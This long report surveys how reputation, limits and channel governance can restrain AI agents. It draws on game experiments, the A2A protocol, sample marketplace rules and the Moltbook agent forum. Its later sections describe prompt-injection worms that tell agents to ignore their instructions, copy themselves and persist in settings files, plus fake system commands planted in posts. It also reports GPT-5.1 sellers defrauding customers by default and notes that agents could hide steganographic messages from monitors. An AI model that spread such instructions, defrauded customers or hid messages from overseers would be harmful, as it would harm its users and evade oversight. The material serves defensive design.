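Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play single rounds of a game much like Friedman and Resnick's. Three were *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-following models. The researchers told the model in half the trials that future partners would see its choice on a public record, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous. The public record raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among the reasoning models and by 3.9 points among the others.

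The partner's reputation had a much larger effect. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with well-regarded partners than with badly regarded ones, and the difference for the other two models was 37 points. In this test, reputation did much more to help models choose whom to trust than to improve their own conduct. However, no future partners appeared, so the models were responding only to a claim about their reputation. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

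Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gave agents an incentive to keep good records. In each round of one of their games, an agent could give up a small reward to give another agent a larger one. No two agents met twice, so the recipient could never return the favour, but it could post a public message about the donor's behaviour. The researchers ran the game five times with each of eight models and told the agents to maximise their own long-term rewards.

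Without the messages, six of the eight models never helped anyone. Of the other two, GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With the messages, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0% to 98%. Some of the lower rates are uncertain because results varied widely between runs.

From the agents' perspective, play in these games would continue indefinitely, although each agent made only four decisions about whether to help. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with public messages. This fits the theory, since a good record is worth nothing after the last round. The reasoning models also helped less when future rewards were worth less.

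Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that praised each other, made false complaints about honest agents and never helped. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked the messages against their own experience. In another test, the researchers replaced each written message with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for these numbers.

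*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries (2026)* reports a less encouraging result from a simulated market in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both the customers and the expert sellers. The sellers knew better than the customers what service each customer needed. They behaved dishonestly by default, and also when instructed to maximise their own economic position. When the agents traded repeatedly, fraud was widespread and private reputations had only small benefits.

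The customers seemed to choose mainly by price, so sellers lost little business by committing fraud. In terms of Gatta and colleagues' model, demand hardly depended on F or M, which removes most of the penalty for cheating. A marketplace that relies on reputation should therefore check whether buying agents turn down sellers with bad records, because even accurate scores will deter little misconduct if they don't.

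An operator's instructions can also change how agents behave. Telling GPT-5.1 sellers to care about others made them less dishonest, though it didn't improve their pricing. Jung and colleagues gave one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, a one-sentence reminder that the best choice in a single round might not give the best total over the whole game. In 30-round games, the gap between its cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder had no such effect on the instruction-following model they tested.

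These experiments show that some models respond to reputation when it affects their rewards and they expect to keep playing. They don't show how often a commercial agent would cheat a real customer, since the rewards were only points or simulated money and no operator had anything to lose.

### The case for limits and checks

Reputations and stakes are meant to make cheating unprofitable, but they don't prevent it. A customer can instead reduce how much an agent is able to take. If a bakery wants an agent to pay $300 of suppliers' bills, it could release $75 at a time and confirm each payment with the supplier before releasing more. The agent could then take no more than $75, which is less than the $96 of income that a reset would cost its operator, so the bakery would not need to require a stake.

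Limits also protect the bakery when deterrence fails. They work on an agent's first day and its last, and they restrict an agent that has obeyed a malicious message as much as one whose operator is a thief. Friedman and Resnick recommend explicit, centrally enforced rules wherever possible and apply their analysis only to conduct that such rules can't control.

However, checks take time and catch only what the checker can recognise. In the GPT-5.1 market, *verifiability* had at best a neutral effect. In studies of such markets, the term usually means that a customer can confirm which service the seller provided, but not whether the customer needed it. A bakery could similarly confirm that an agent had filed its tax return without knowing whether the return claimed every deduction. Payment limits also don't prevent a leak of bank details, which could cost the bakery far more than the price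 of the job.

The bakery could give its accounting agent read access to invoices and bank transactions, withhold the passwords, and have a person approve every payment. It could still use ratings to judge how well the agent matches invoices, but would not have to rely on them to prevent theft.

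## Setting up and governing a channel for agents

The bakery can restrict its own accounting agent, but not the agents of suppliers and strangers that send it messages. The company that runs the channel can restrict those agents, because it decides who may join and what they may send. A service that only takes orders from agents has a simpler task, since it deals with each agent directly.

### Separating agents from other visitors

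To set up an agent entrance, the furniture shop needs to tell agents' traffic from everyone else's. Each of the following methods misses some agents. The shop can build a separate interface for agents or sort the visitors to its existing site. Chan and colleagues also suggest reserving a block of internet addresses for agents or carrying their traffic over separate routing systems.

| Method | Agents it identifies | How it fails |
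|---|---|---|
| Separate interface | Those that choose to use it | Others stay on the public website |
| Signed requests | Those whose providers sign | Unsigned agents look like any other visitor |
| Reserved addresses | Those that run from these addresses | An agent on a customer's laptop shares her address |
| Behavioural tests | Those that act unlike people | Slow agents pass, and some fast people don't |

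Only behavioural tests work on an agent whose operator doesn't want to cooperate. Chan and colleagues point out that an online shop that gives suspiciously fast visitors fewer functions has in effect created a channel for agents, even if it never built a separate one.

The shop can encourage agents to use the agent entrance by setting a higher rate limit there. Suppose it allows each visitor 30 requests a minute on the website and 600 at the agent entrance. An agent comparing 300 desks would need ten minutes on the website but only half a minute at the entrance, while a person would rarely notice the lower limit. However, an operator could also make 600 requests a minute on the website by spreading them over 20 accounts, so the incentive depends on the shop's ability to spot accounts that belong to the same operator.

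Other computer systems often use this kind of separation. Chan and colleagues mention payment companies that isolate the systems holding card data, and Wi-Fi routers that put visitors on a guest network with fewer privileges. If many services kept separate records of agents' transactions, economists could use them to study how agents affect the economy.

The main limit of monitoring the entrance is that the shop will miss most incidents if few agents use it. Programs that aren't agents may use it too, but Chan and colleagues think this matters less, because the shop's rules would apply to them as well.

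It can also be hard to say what counts as agent traffic. A customer's AI assistant might write a short script that checks the price of a desk every hour and orders the desk when the price falls. The script contains no language model, but an agent wrote it. The shop can avoid this question by applying the entrance's rules to every automated order.

### One exchange between two agents

The operator of an agent-to-agent channel has to govern conversations it isn't part of. A2A, the open standard for these conversations, provides the format but few of the rules. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains how an exchange works.

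Suppose the bakery's assistant needs the accounting agent to reconcile March's invoices. It fetches the accounting agent's card, a file at a fixed location on the accounting firm's domain. The card is public so that new customers can find it, but using the agent normally requires a login. The card lists the agent's skills, its login methods and the addresses where it accepts messages, in order of preference. The assistant's software takes the first address whose message format it supports. If it supports none of the formats, the exchange ends.

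The assistant then sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The accounting agent may answer a simple question directly. For a longer job, it creates a *task* with an identification number and a fixed set of possible states. The task starts as submitted and then becomes working. If the agent needs a missing invoice or access to a bank account, it can pause the task and ask for it. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and neither side can reopen it.

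By default, the assistant's software waits for a reply, which comes when the task ends or pauses. For a job that takes twenty minutes, it can instead request an immediate reply and check back at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the accounting agent an address to notify. The finished spreadsheet arrives as an *artifact*, the standard's term for anything a task produces.

"Completed" means only that the accounting agent has declared the job finished. The standard includes no check of whether the invoices match. A2A lets agents keep their workings private, so the bakery's assistant can't see whether the accounting agent passed the job to someone else. The listed skills are only names, tags and examples with no agreed meaning, so two agents that both advertise "invoice reconciliation" may offer quite different services.

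The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", but the customer still has to decide whose keys to accept.

The accounting agent also can't necessarily tell who is asking. The data company Eon describes this problem in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, after moving three specialised agents out of its main assistant and connecting them through A2A. Eon found that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person making a request, or enough information about an answer's origins for a second person to check it. At the bakery, an apprentice could ask the assistant for everyone's wages, and the accounting agent would see only a request from the bakery. Eon would choose A2A again, but its experience shows that a channel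 needs additional rules about identity.

Longer chains make the problem worse. The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that passes from a person to her assistant, then to a specialised agent, and finally to an outside service, which may see only the last agent in the chain. The group recommends that each agent pass on a record of who made the original request, and that permissions shrink at every step, so that no agent can do more than the one that gave it the task.

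### Who may join and how much they may send

How strict a channel can be depends on how much its members have in common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A marketplace channel is in the second situation. Its operator can't inspect members' agents the way an employer can, but it can require members to accept conditions before they join.

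The main condition for joining is usually proof of which operator is responsible for an agent. The OpenID Foundation group proposes checking members from many companies automatically through *trust anchors*, organisations whose keys everyone agrees to accept and which vouch for the keys of others. If a check fails, the channel should reject the message rather than fall back on an old key or a manual list. This is safer, but an outage at a trust anchor could lock out honest agents.

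An agent that only reads job adverts could remain anonymous, but one that bids for jobs needs an operator who can pay compensation. Whoever runs the channel also has to decide whether any member may contact any other, a question that Chan and colleagues leave open. Without restrictions, each new identifier gives spammers another address to contact.

Limits on messages can reduce this problem. The most useful one restricts how many *new* agents a member may contact, because a cap on total messages could block legitimate work, such as two agents exchanging hundreds of messages to sort out a year's invoices. Suppose a tenth of the agents that receive a worm obey it and forward it to agents that haven't yet seen it. If each hijacked agent can contact 100 new agents an hour, the number of hijacked agents grows elevenfold every hour, from one to 1,331 in three hours. With a limit of five new contacts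 an hour, the number grows by half every hour and takes almost 18 hours to reach 1,331, which gives a human moderator a chance to stop the outbreak even if it starts overnight.

The limit should cover all of an operator's agents together. Otherwise, an operator can get a higher limit by registering more agents.

Members can also overload a channel without bad intentions. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that share a daily allowance of requests to an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its own task, and together they use up the allowance long before it resets. In the GovSim simulations by Piatti and others, which Reid and colleagues cite, language models managing fisheries and pastures usually exhausted them quickly when given only neutral instructions. Asking operators to hold back won't solve this, because those that do will lose out to the others.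 Reid and colleagues recommend enforced quotas or prices, along with automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high.

### Messages that people can read

Agents can communicate in plain English, but a shorter format may work better. Chan and colleagues describe a protocol by Marro and others (2024) that lets agents agree in ordinary language on a more efficient data format and then switch to it. Software can check structured data more easily than prose, but someone investigating a dispute can't read the data without knowing what each field means. A channel could therefore allow any format whose users publish its definition, and provide a tool that converts messages in that format into readable text.

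People and agents can still misunderstand a message that looks clear. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" may mean different things to two companies. The bakery's assistant might mark a payment as authorised to mean that it is within budget, and the accounting agent might take this as an instruction to pay. Enforcing a format doesn't prevent such mistakes, so the channel's rules also need to define important terms.

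Agents could still hide secret messages in readable, innocent-looking text, for instance through their choice of words (*steganography*). Chan and colleagues list detecting such messages as an open question. A readability rule helps explain accidents and catch careless wrongdoers, but agents trying to hide something may get around it.

### Inspection and confidentiality

A channel operator that can read every message can stop a worm before it reaches most members, spot a scammer who sends the same offer to hundreds of agents, and settle arguments about what an agent promised. The operator may also be the only party likely to notice some kinds of misconduct. Agents that agree to keep prices high won't report each other, because they all benefit, and an agent hijacked by a worm is unlikely to report it.

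Members have good reasons to object. Invoices reveal a bakery's suppliers, prices and cash flow. A marketplace that also sells its own bookkeeping service could read its rivals' offers and undercut them. A central archive of everybody's messages is an attractive target for thieves. Inspection also offers less protection than it appears to, since it can miss hidden messages and agents can use other channels. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may open new channels while it is running that its operator didn't plan for.

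Some inspection tools also change the messages. Reid and colleagues suggest having an intermediate layer rephrase messages, which can break up malicious instructions. But software that rewrites an invoice might change an amount or a date. Rewriting would also invalidate the sender's signature and make the marketplace partly responsible for the message's content.

The operator can avoid much of the conflict by recording each message's sender, recipient, time, size and task number without reading its content. These records are enough to reveal an agent that suddenly sends messages of identical size to 500 recipients it has never contacted. Price-fixing may also show up in the prices themselves, which the marketplace has to know anyway.

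To help settle disputes, the channel can store a *fingerprint* of each private message without seeing the text. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If the bakery later claims that the accounting agent promised a refund, the bakery shows the marketplace the message, and the marketplace checks it against the fingerprint. The software should add a random string to the message before calculating the code. Otherwise, a moderator could guess a short message such as "yes" and check the guess against the fingerprint.

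Reid and colleagues recommend *taint tracing*, in which each piece of data has a tag showing where it came from and keeps the tag as it moves from agent to agent. Investigators can then follow a malicious instruction back to its source. Tracing is less reliable if the operator can't read the messages, because it then has to rely on members' software to attach the right tags, and a hijacked agent might leave them out.

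A marketplace should probably inspect public posts and keep private messages sealed, with filters running on the recipient's side. The case for inspecting everything is stronger on a channel where agents control a power grid, because a single undetected harmful message could do far more damage than a leaked invoice.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

When a job passes from one company to another, each company usually has half of the record. Reid and colleagues note that the companies' logs and identity systems don't fit together by default. The simplest remedy is to have both companies record the same task ID. A2A already provides one, and a second ID that groups related tasks.

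The OpenID Foundation group wants records that cover every step from the original prompt to the final action. It suggests either building logging into every agent or sending all traffic through a central gateway. A gateway is easier to run, but it puts everyone's traffic in one place. A marketplace with confidential messages would do better to require members to keep their own detailed logs and hand over the relevant parts in a dispute.

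Members can't do this if their software loses its task records. According to Ghumare, the A2A toolkits store tasks in temporary memory unless a developer connects a database, so a restart erases them. Public posts also need protection from later changes. Reid and colleagues mention a flaw in the agent forum Moltbook that let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after someone had checked it. A channel should keep the original version of every post and the time of each edit.

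How long to keep the logs depends on how long damage can go unnoticed. If the bakery doesn't discover a wrongly matched invoice until it files its tax return, a 90-day log won't help. But keeping logs forever isn't sensible, because even without message texts they show who does business with whom. A bookkeeping marketplace might keep its basic records for 18 months, which covers the tax year and some time to investigate. A channel for booking restaurant tables could delete its records after a few weeks.

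### Moderation and appeals

No group of people can read a busy channel as fast as agents write to it, so software has to do most of the sorting. Because malicious messages are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a channel carries a million messages a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 99 malicious messages and 9,999 harmless ones. If the marketplace suspended the sender of every flagged message, about 99 in every 100 suspensions would be mistakes.

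Automatic penalties should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, such as holding a message for a few minutes or lowering the sender's limit on new contacts. A person should decide on anything that could ruin a business. Moderators also need a manageable number of cases, because people start to ignore warnings that come too often, as Chan and colleagues observe about human oversight of agents in general. In the example, the marketplace might refer a sender to moderators only after several flagged messages or complaints from recipients.

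An operator facing exclusion needs to know which rule its agent broke and which messages are at issue. Disclosing this can conflict with Reid and colleagues' recommendation to keep the triggers for automatic slowdowns secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. The marketplace could publish the rule ("no mass messages to strangers") and keep the exact threshold secret from members, but show it to whoever hears the appeal.

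That person should not be the moderator who made the original decision and, for exclusions, should preferably not work for the marketplace. A marketplace earns fees from large operators and may compete with small ones, so it has an interest in many of these decisions. Outside reviewers cost money, but a channel that handles people's livelihoods can cover that cost from its fees.

### Who writes the rules

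A single platform can write and enforce most of these rules on its own. It can change them within a day, and it knows its members better than anyone else does. But it may choose rules that serve its own interests over those of its members. For example, Chan and colleagues warn that businesses funded by advertising could favour protocols that make it hard for agents to block advertisements. Operators also have to adapt their agents to each platform if every platform has its own rules.

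Industry foundations have taken over much of the work on common formats. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also looks after MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by any one vendor. In February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members and a board chair from Amazon's cloud business (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). This spreads control beyond one company, but the members announced that month were mainly companies that sell or use the technology, and small customers such as the bakery have little influence.

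Control over the format matters because changes take a lot of work to adopt. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, changed the format so much that software written for the previous version couldn't read the new messages without modification. It was another four months before the official JavaScript toolkit was updated. It is also unclear how widely A2A is used. The Linux Foundation counts more than 150 organisations that support the standard, but supporters don't necessarily use it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

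A2A has no standard directory of agents, and the design of a future directory will affect who can exclude whom. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID, a project that would let agents find each other through the Domain Name System, which computers already use to look up websites. Anyone with a domain could list an agent, and no central registry could keep rivals out. But fraudsters would also be harder to keep out, so each channel would need its own checks on who joins.

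Standards bodies offer a more open process than a single company, though often a slower one. The IETF is still working on its standard for signed web requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for comments on the security of AI agents. The OpenID Foundation group urged NIST to recommend maximum lifetimes for agents' access tokens and to encourage AI companies to accept safer credentials than the fixed keys most of them require. NIST's recommendations could influence what companies buy, but private companies generally don't have to follow them.

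Only the state can impose rules on a channel whose owner doesn't want them. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty protects people, so it does not apply to a conversation between two agents, but it can apply when the accounting agent writes to the baker herself. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could help providers meet this duty, which would give providers a legal reason to adopt them.

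### Controls for agents from different organisations

Reid and colleagues divide the work among the organisations that run agents, the agreement between them, and the infrastructure their agents use. The table gives their main suggestions for four problems.

| Problem | Each organisation | Shared agreement | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents interpret a message differently | Structured messages | Common definitions, joint tests, a way to settle disputes | Enforced formats, a shared test environment |
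| Malicious instructions spread | Filters, rephrasing, few permissions | Joint exercises with a deliberately compromised agent | Monitored channels, tags that show where data came from |
| An agent bargains in bad faith | Human approval of large or irreversible deals | Standards of conduct, named arbitrators, cancellation periods | Binding commitments, reputation records, proofs that reveal no details |
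| Agents exhaust a shared resource | None that works alone | Usage limits, joint simulations | Quotas, prices, automatic slowdowns |

The joint exercises are the hardest to replace because a company on its own can test whether a malicious message fools its agent, but not whether the agent's reply would then fool a supplier's agent. Companies may be reluctant to take part, since the exercises show competitors where their agents are weak. A marketplace can make participation a condition of membership and share only the general findings.

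Several of the controls work slowly. Once an agent has sent data or made a binding commitment to another company, its operator can't take either back without that company's cooperation or a legal process. Arbitrators may take weeks to settle a dispute over a deal that two agents made in a second. Cancellation periods help because they delay when a deal becomes final, although sellers then wait longer for their money.

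The framework summarises existing research and conversations with industry, so it is better evidence of which controls specialists favour than of how much each one reduces harm. Some of the problems are also known mainly from simulations. A new channel could start with the controls that are easiest to set up, such as common definitions and limits on new contacts, and add others as its operators learn what goes wrong.

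### Sample rules for a marketplace channel

These rules are for a marketplace where businesses hire bookkeeping agents. No one has tested the figures, and a marketplace should adjust them to its own records.

1. Anyone may read job adverts. To send messages, an agent needs its own credential and an operator whose identity the marketplace has verified. Other members see a pseudonym unless the operator chooses to give its name.
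2. Credentials expire after 15 minutes, and agents renew them automatically. The channel rejects any message whose credential it can't verify.
3. A new operator's agents may together contact five new agents an hour. The limit rises to 50 after 20 jobs that paying customers have accepted. Replies don't count.
4. Members use published message formats. "Authorised" means that the customer has approved the stated payment to the stated recipient.
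5. A message asking for access to an account never counts as permission. The customer grants access separately, for one task, and sends any password or key directly to the service that needs it.
6. The marketplace may read public posts. It can't read private messages, but records the sender, recipient, time, size, task number and fingerprint of each one.
7. The marketplace keeps these records for 18 months, and members keep the texts of their messages for the same period. If a member can't produce a message that matters to a dispute, the arbitrator may assume that it supports the other side.
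8. Either party may cancel a job worth more than $500 within 24 hours, unless the customer has already accepted the work.
9. Software may hold a private message for up to an hour on the basis of these records, or a public post on the basis of its content. It may also lower an agent's limits. Only a person may suspend an operator for more than a day, except when the marketplace closes the whole channel in an emergency.
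10. A suspended operator receives the rule, the evidence and the name of the responsible moderator's team within one working day. Its customers receive their files and the contact details of other agents that can finish the work.
11. An operator may appeal within 14 days. A reviewer from outside the marketplace sees all the evidence, including secret thresholds, and decides within ten working days.
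12. The marketplace gives 30 days' notice of changes to the rules, except for urgent security fixes. Every three months, it publishes how many messages it held, how many operators it suspended and how many appeals succeeded.

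## Impersonation, scams and malicious instructions on agent channels

Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 with almost none of these rules. Anyone can read it, so researchers have been able to measure many of the abuses that followed.

### How agents join and post

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities called *submolts*, comment on each other's posts, and vote them up or down. Other agents' votes determine an agent's *karma*, a public score. People may read the site but aren't supposed to post.

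An agent joins Moltbook by registering itself through a sign-up link that a person gives it. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), linking the account to a human operator was optional. Each agent has a *token*, a secret code that its software sends with every request. Anyone who has the token can post as that agent.

Most of the forum's members run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. The owner writes files that set the agent's personality and posting rules. A timer, called a heartbeat, typically wakes the agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post.

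### The exposed database

Three days after Moltbook launched, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that such a key is harmless if the database checks what each user may see. Moltbook had no such check, so anyone could read and change the whole database.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit how many accounts one person could register or check whether a poster was an agent or a person with a script. In Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report, Wiz's Gal Nagli claims to have registered 500,000 accounts with one agent, about a third of the total.

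The database also contained every agent's token, so an outsider could take over any account, including those with the most karma. It held 4,060 unencrypted private conversations, and in some of them agents had shared keys to other services, such as OpenAI's. Wiz also confirmed the editing flaw that Reid and colleagues mention by changing a post. An attacker could have used this flaw to add malicious instructions to popular posts.

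Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and described the flaw at 22:06. Moltbook secured the tokens by 23:29 and the private messages by 00:13. At 00:31 Wiz noticed that posts were still editable, and Moltbook fixed that by 00:44. It closed the last gap at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. The site also went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every token.

A channel can avoid storing such tokens by having each agent sign its messages with a private key that stays on its owner's computer. The database then needs only public keys, and a thief who copies it can't post as anyone. Readers who keep their own copies of the public keys can also detect an edited post. But an owner who loses the private key loses the account and its karma, unless the site has another way to recognise its members.

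Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, and Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reports that the two founders were to join Meta's AI research division. In The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, Meta executive Vishal Shah describes the site as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", although Wiz had found no such verification five weeks before Meta confirmed the purchase.

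### Votes, replies and norms

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) is the longest study of Moltbook and covers the site's first eight months, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected up to 6 October. Only about 185,000 accounts, 12% of those registered, had ever posted or commented. Weekly active accounts peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%, but the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts a day in October.

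Agents on Moltbook cast 13.5 million votes, of which only 0.31% were downvotes. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for this difference, including hidden disapproval and the author's standing, and rejected them all.

Karma is therefore a poor way to spot bad agents. A low score may only mean that nobody noticed the agent's posts, and attention on the site is very uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

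Conversations on Moltbook are short. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three comments, and it was barely longer in larger discussions. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, found that most exchanges on Moltbook went only one way, as if agents were broadcasting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that agents imitate the surface of social media without any sustained exchange.

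*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more social behavior in a month of data on 148,000 agents. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities, and enforced them on others. The findings are compatible, since an agent can copy a submolt's style without ever answering a reply. If agents do respond to karma, anyone who can fake votes can influence what those agents post.

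### Who was posting

All these studies observed accounts, and a person may have dictated an agent's posts or used its token to post directly. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to separate these posts from those agents made on their own, because a heartbeat should produce posts at regular intervals.

Li measured the time between each account's posts and divided the standard deviation by the average. An agent that posts every four hours, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, scores about 0.08. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 accounts in the data (9,838) had at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1 and 29.9% were in between.

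An agent can post irregularly without human help. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists some ordinary causes: another agent mentions it, its owner's laptop shuts down, or it wakes up and decides not to post. Skipping posts can be enough to put an agent outside Li's autonomous group. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions scores 0.71, and it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to score below 0.5. Regular timing is better evidence of automation, but a simple script on a timer would pass the same test.

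Li used the shutdown as a second test. Owners had to log their agents in again because their tokens had been cancelled, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive owners, though those owners might only have restarted their agents. Of the accounts Li had classed as autonomous, 75.4% disappeared from the data. Some would probably have left anyway, but a channel that cancels all its credentials should expect to lose many agents whose owners aren't watching.

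The evidence of staging is stronger for some famous posts. In one, an agent appeared to urge others to invent a secret language, but The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged it. Li traced six widely shared themes, such as claims of consciousness, and found that none clearly started with an autonomous agent.

De Marzo and colleagues argue that Moltbook has too much activity for sustained human control of each interaction to be plausible. People can't be typing every post, but they could still be writing scripts or detailed instructions. Moltbook is therefore good evidence of what an agent will encounter on an open channel, since a malicious post is dangerous whoever wrote it, but much weaker evidence of how agents behave when left to themselves.

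Moltbook added a puzzle in early February to keep humans from posting, but a person can solve it by hand or with a language model. A rule that admits only agents is hard to enforce. A channel would do better to link every account to a responsible operator and limit how many accounts each operator can have. That would inconvenience firms with many legitimate agents and exclude owners who need to stay anonymous.

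### Instructions that spread

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to check 228,684 Moltbook posts from the site's first seventeen days for harmful content, including prompt injections. The model classed 18.28% as harmful, but most of these were in the "manipulative" category, where it disagreed with human reviewers most often. The 1.48% classed as explicitly malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, is a more reliable figure. A security expert reviewed the posts in that category. The study didn't measure how many agents followed instructions in the harmful posts.

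Cohen and others showed in 2024 how a worm could spread between email assistants that stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the malicious text told the assistant to ignore its other instructions, do something harmful and copy the text into its output. The next assistant then stored the copy. The worm never ran on public email, but in a test with 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees, about one in five of the messages generated in one set-up compromised a new assistant.

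Newer worms last longer because they alter the agent. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested one against OpenClaw on an isolated network. A hijacked agent saved the worm's instruction in a settings file that it read at every start, so restarting the agent didn't remove it. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, but the procedure allowed repeated attempts, so this is not the success rate for a single message. The worm spread through as many as five agents in a row. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that also spread between different agent programs.

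When agents passed the attack's text on in their own messages, they introduced errors that weakened it. The attack worked better, succeeding 82% of the time, when agents recommended a malicious add-on, because each victim installed the same file, though this also gives the channel a single file to block.

Microsoft found that testing agents one at a time can be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injected instructions in a simulated marketplace, but in a network of agents, even leading models such as GPT-5 struggled, and single malicious messages spread from agent to agent. The tests involved different models, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

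### How many contacts stop a worm

Suppose each hijacked agent sends the instruction once to 20 agents that haven't seen it, and each recipient has a 10% chance of obeying. Each hijacked agent then hijacks two others on average, so the number of newly hijacked agents doubles each round. Starting from one agent, the tenth doubling adds 1,024, for a total of 2,047. About 18% of such outbreaks would die out early by chance.

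If the channel allows only eight contacts, each hijacked agent hijacks 0.8 others on average. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. Individual outbreaks may be larger, but they end. An outbreak can keep growing indefinitely only if the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of success is more than 1.

| Chance that a contact obeys | Hijacked by each agent with 20 contacts | Hijacked by each agent with 8 contacts |
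|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 63% | 12.6 | 5.0 |

If one agent in five obeys a malicious instruction, eight contacts per agent are enough to keep it spreading. If 63% obey, the channel could allow each agent only one contact, which would make it useless. Protecting agents better has the same effect as reducing their contacts. Cutting the chance that an agent obeys from 10% to 4% ends the outbreak even with 20 contacts per agent.

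The limit of eight also has to apply to the whole time an agent is hijacked. The sample rules allow a new operator five new contacts an hour. If each contact has a 10% chance of being hijacked, a hijacked agent would hijack one other every two hours on average, so moderators would have to stop each one within two hours for the outbreak to shrink. The hourly limit would also slow honest business. An agent that wants quotes from 20 bookkeepers would need about four hours to contact them all.

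A public forum is harder to protect, because one post can reach thousands of agents. De Marzo and colleagues argue that attention on Moltbook is so concentrated that false information could persist however small its chance of spreading from one agent to another. They infer this from network theory rather than from an actual outbreak, but it shows why limiting private messages isn't enough. A channel could hold posts that contain commands until a moderator has checked them, starting with the most widely read accounts. This would delay urgent security warnings, which often contain commands too.

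Cohen's team also built a detector that flags outputs closely resembling inputs. It caught every worm message in their test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. That false alarm rate is higher than the 1% in the earlier filter example, where almost every alarm was false. Many of the detector's false alarms would probably come from agents forwarding an invoice or quoting a question.

Zhang and colleagues found that isolating OpenClaw from the rest of the computer stopped their worm completely. OpenClaw already includes this protection, but none of the deployments they examined had turned on the controls that would stop the worm. A channel could require its members to be isolated, but it would have trouble checking, and isolated agents can't do some of the work their owners want.

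### Spam and manufactured votes

On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts on Moltbook in a single minute. 10a Labs linked it to a second account and attributed 7,179 posts to the pair, about 3% of the posts it studied. One campaign offered to trade karma for karma, and the other hid fake system commands in its posts for agents to upvote and follow the sender.

Comments were an even bigger problem. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, sometimes less than a second apart. After Moltbook intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that about half of the comments they stored are on spam-flooded posts, which make up less than 1% of all posts. Their figure covers the full eight months, so it doesn't show how much flooding continued after the intervention.

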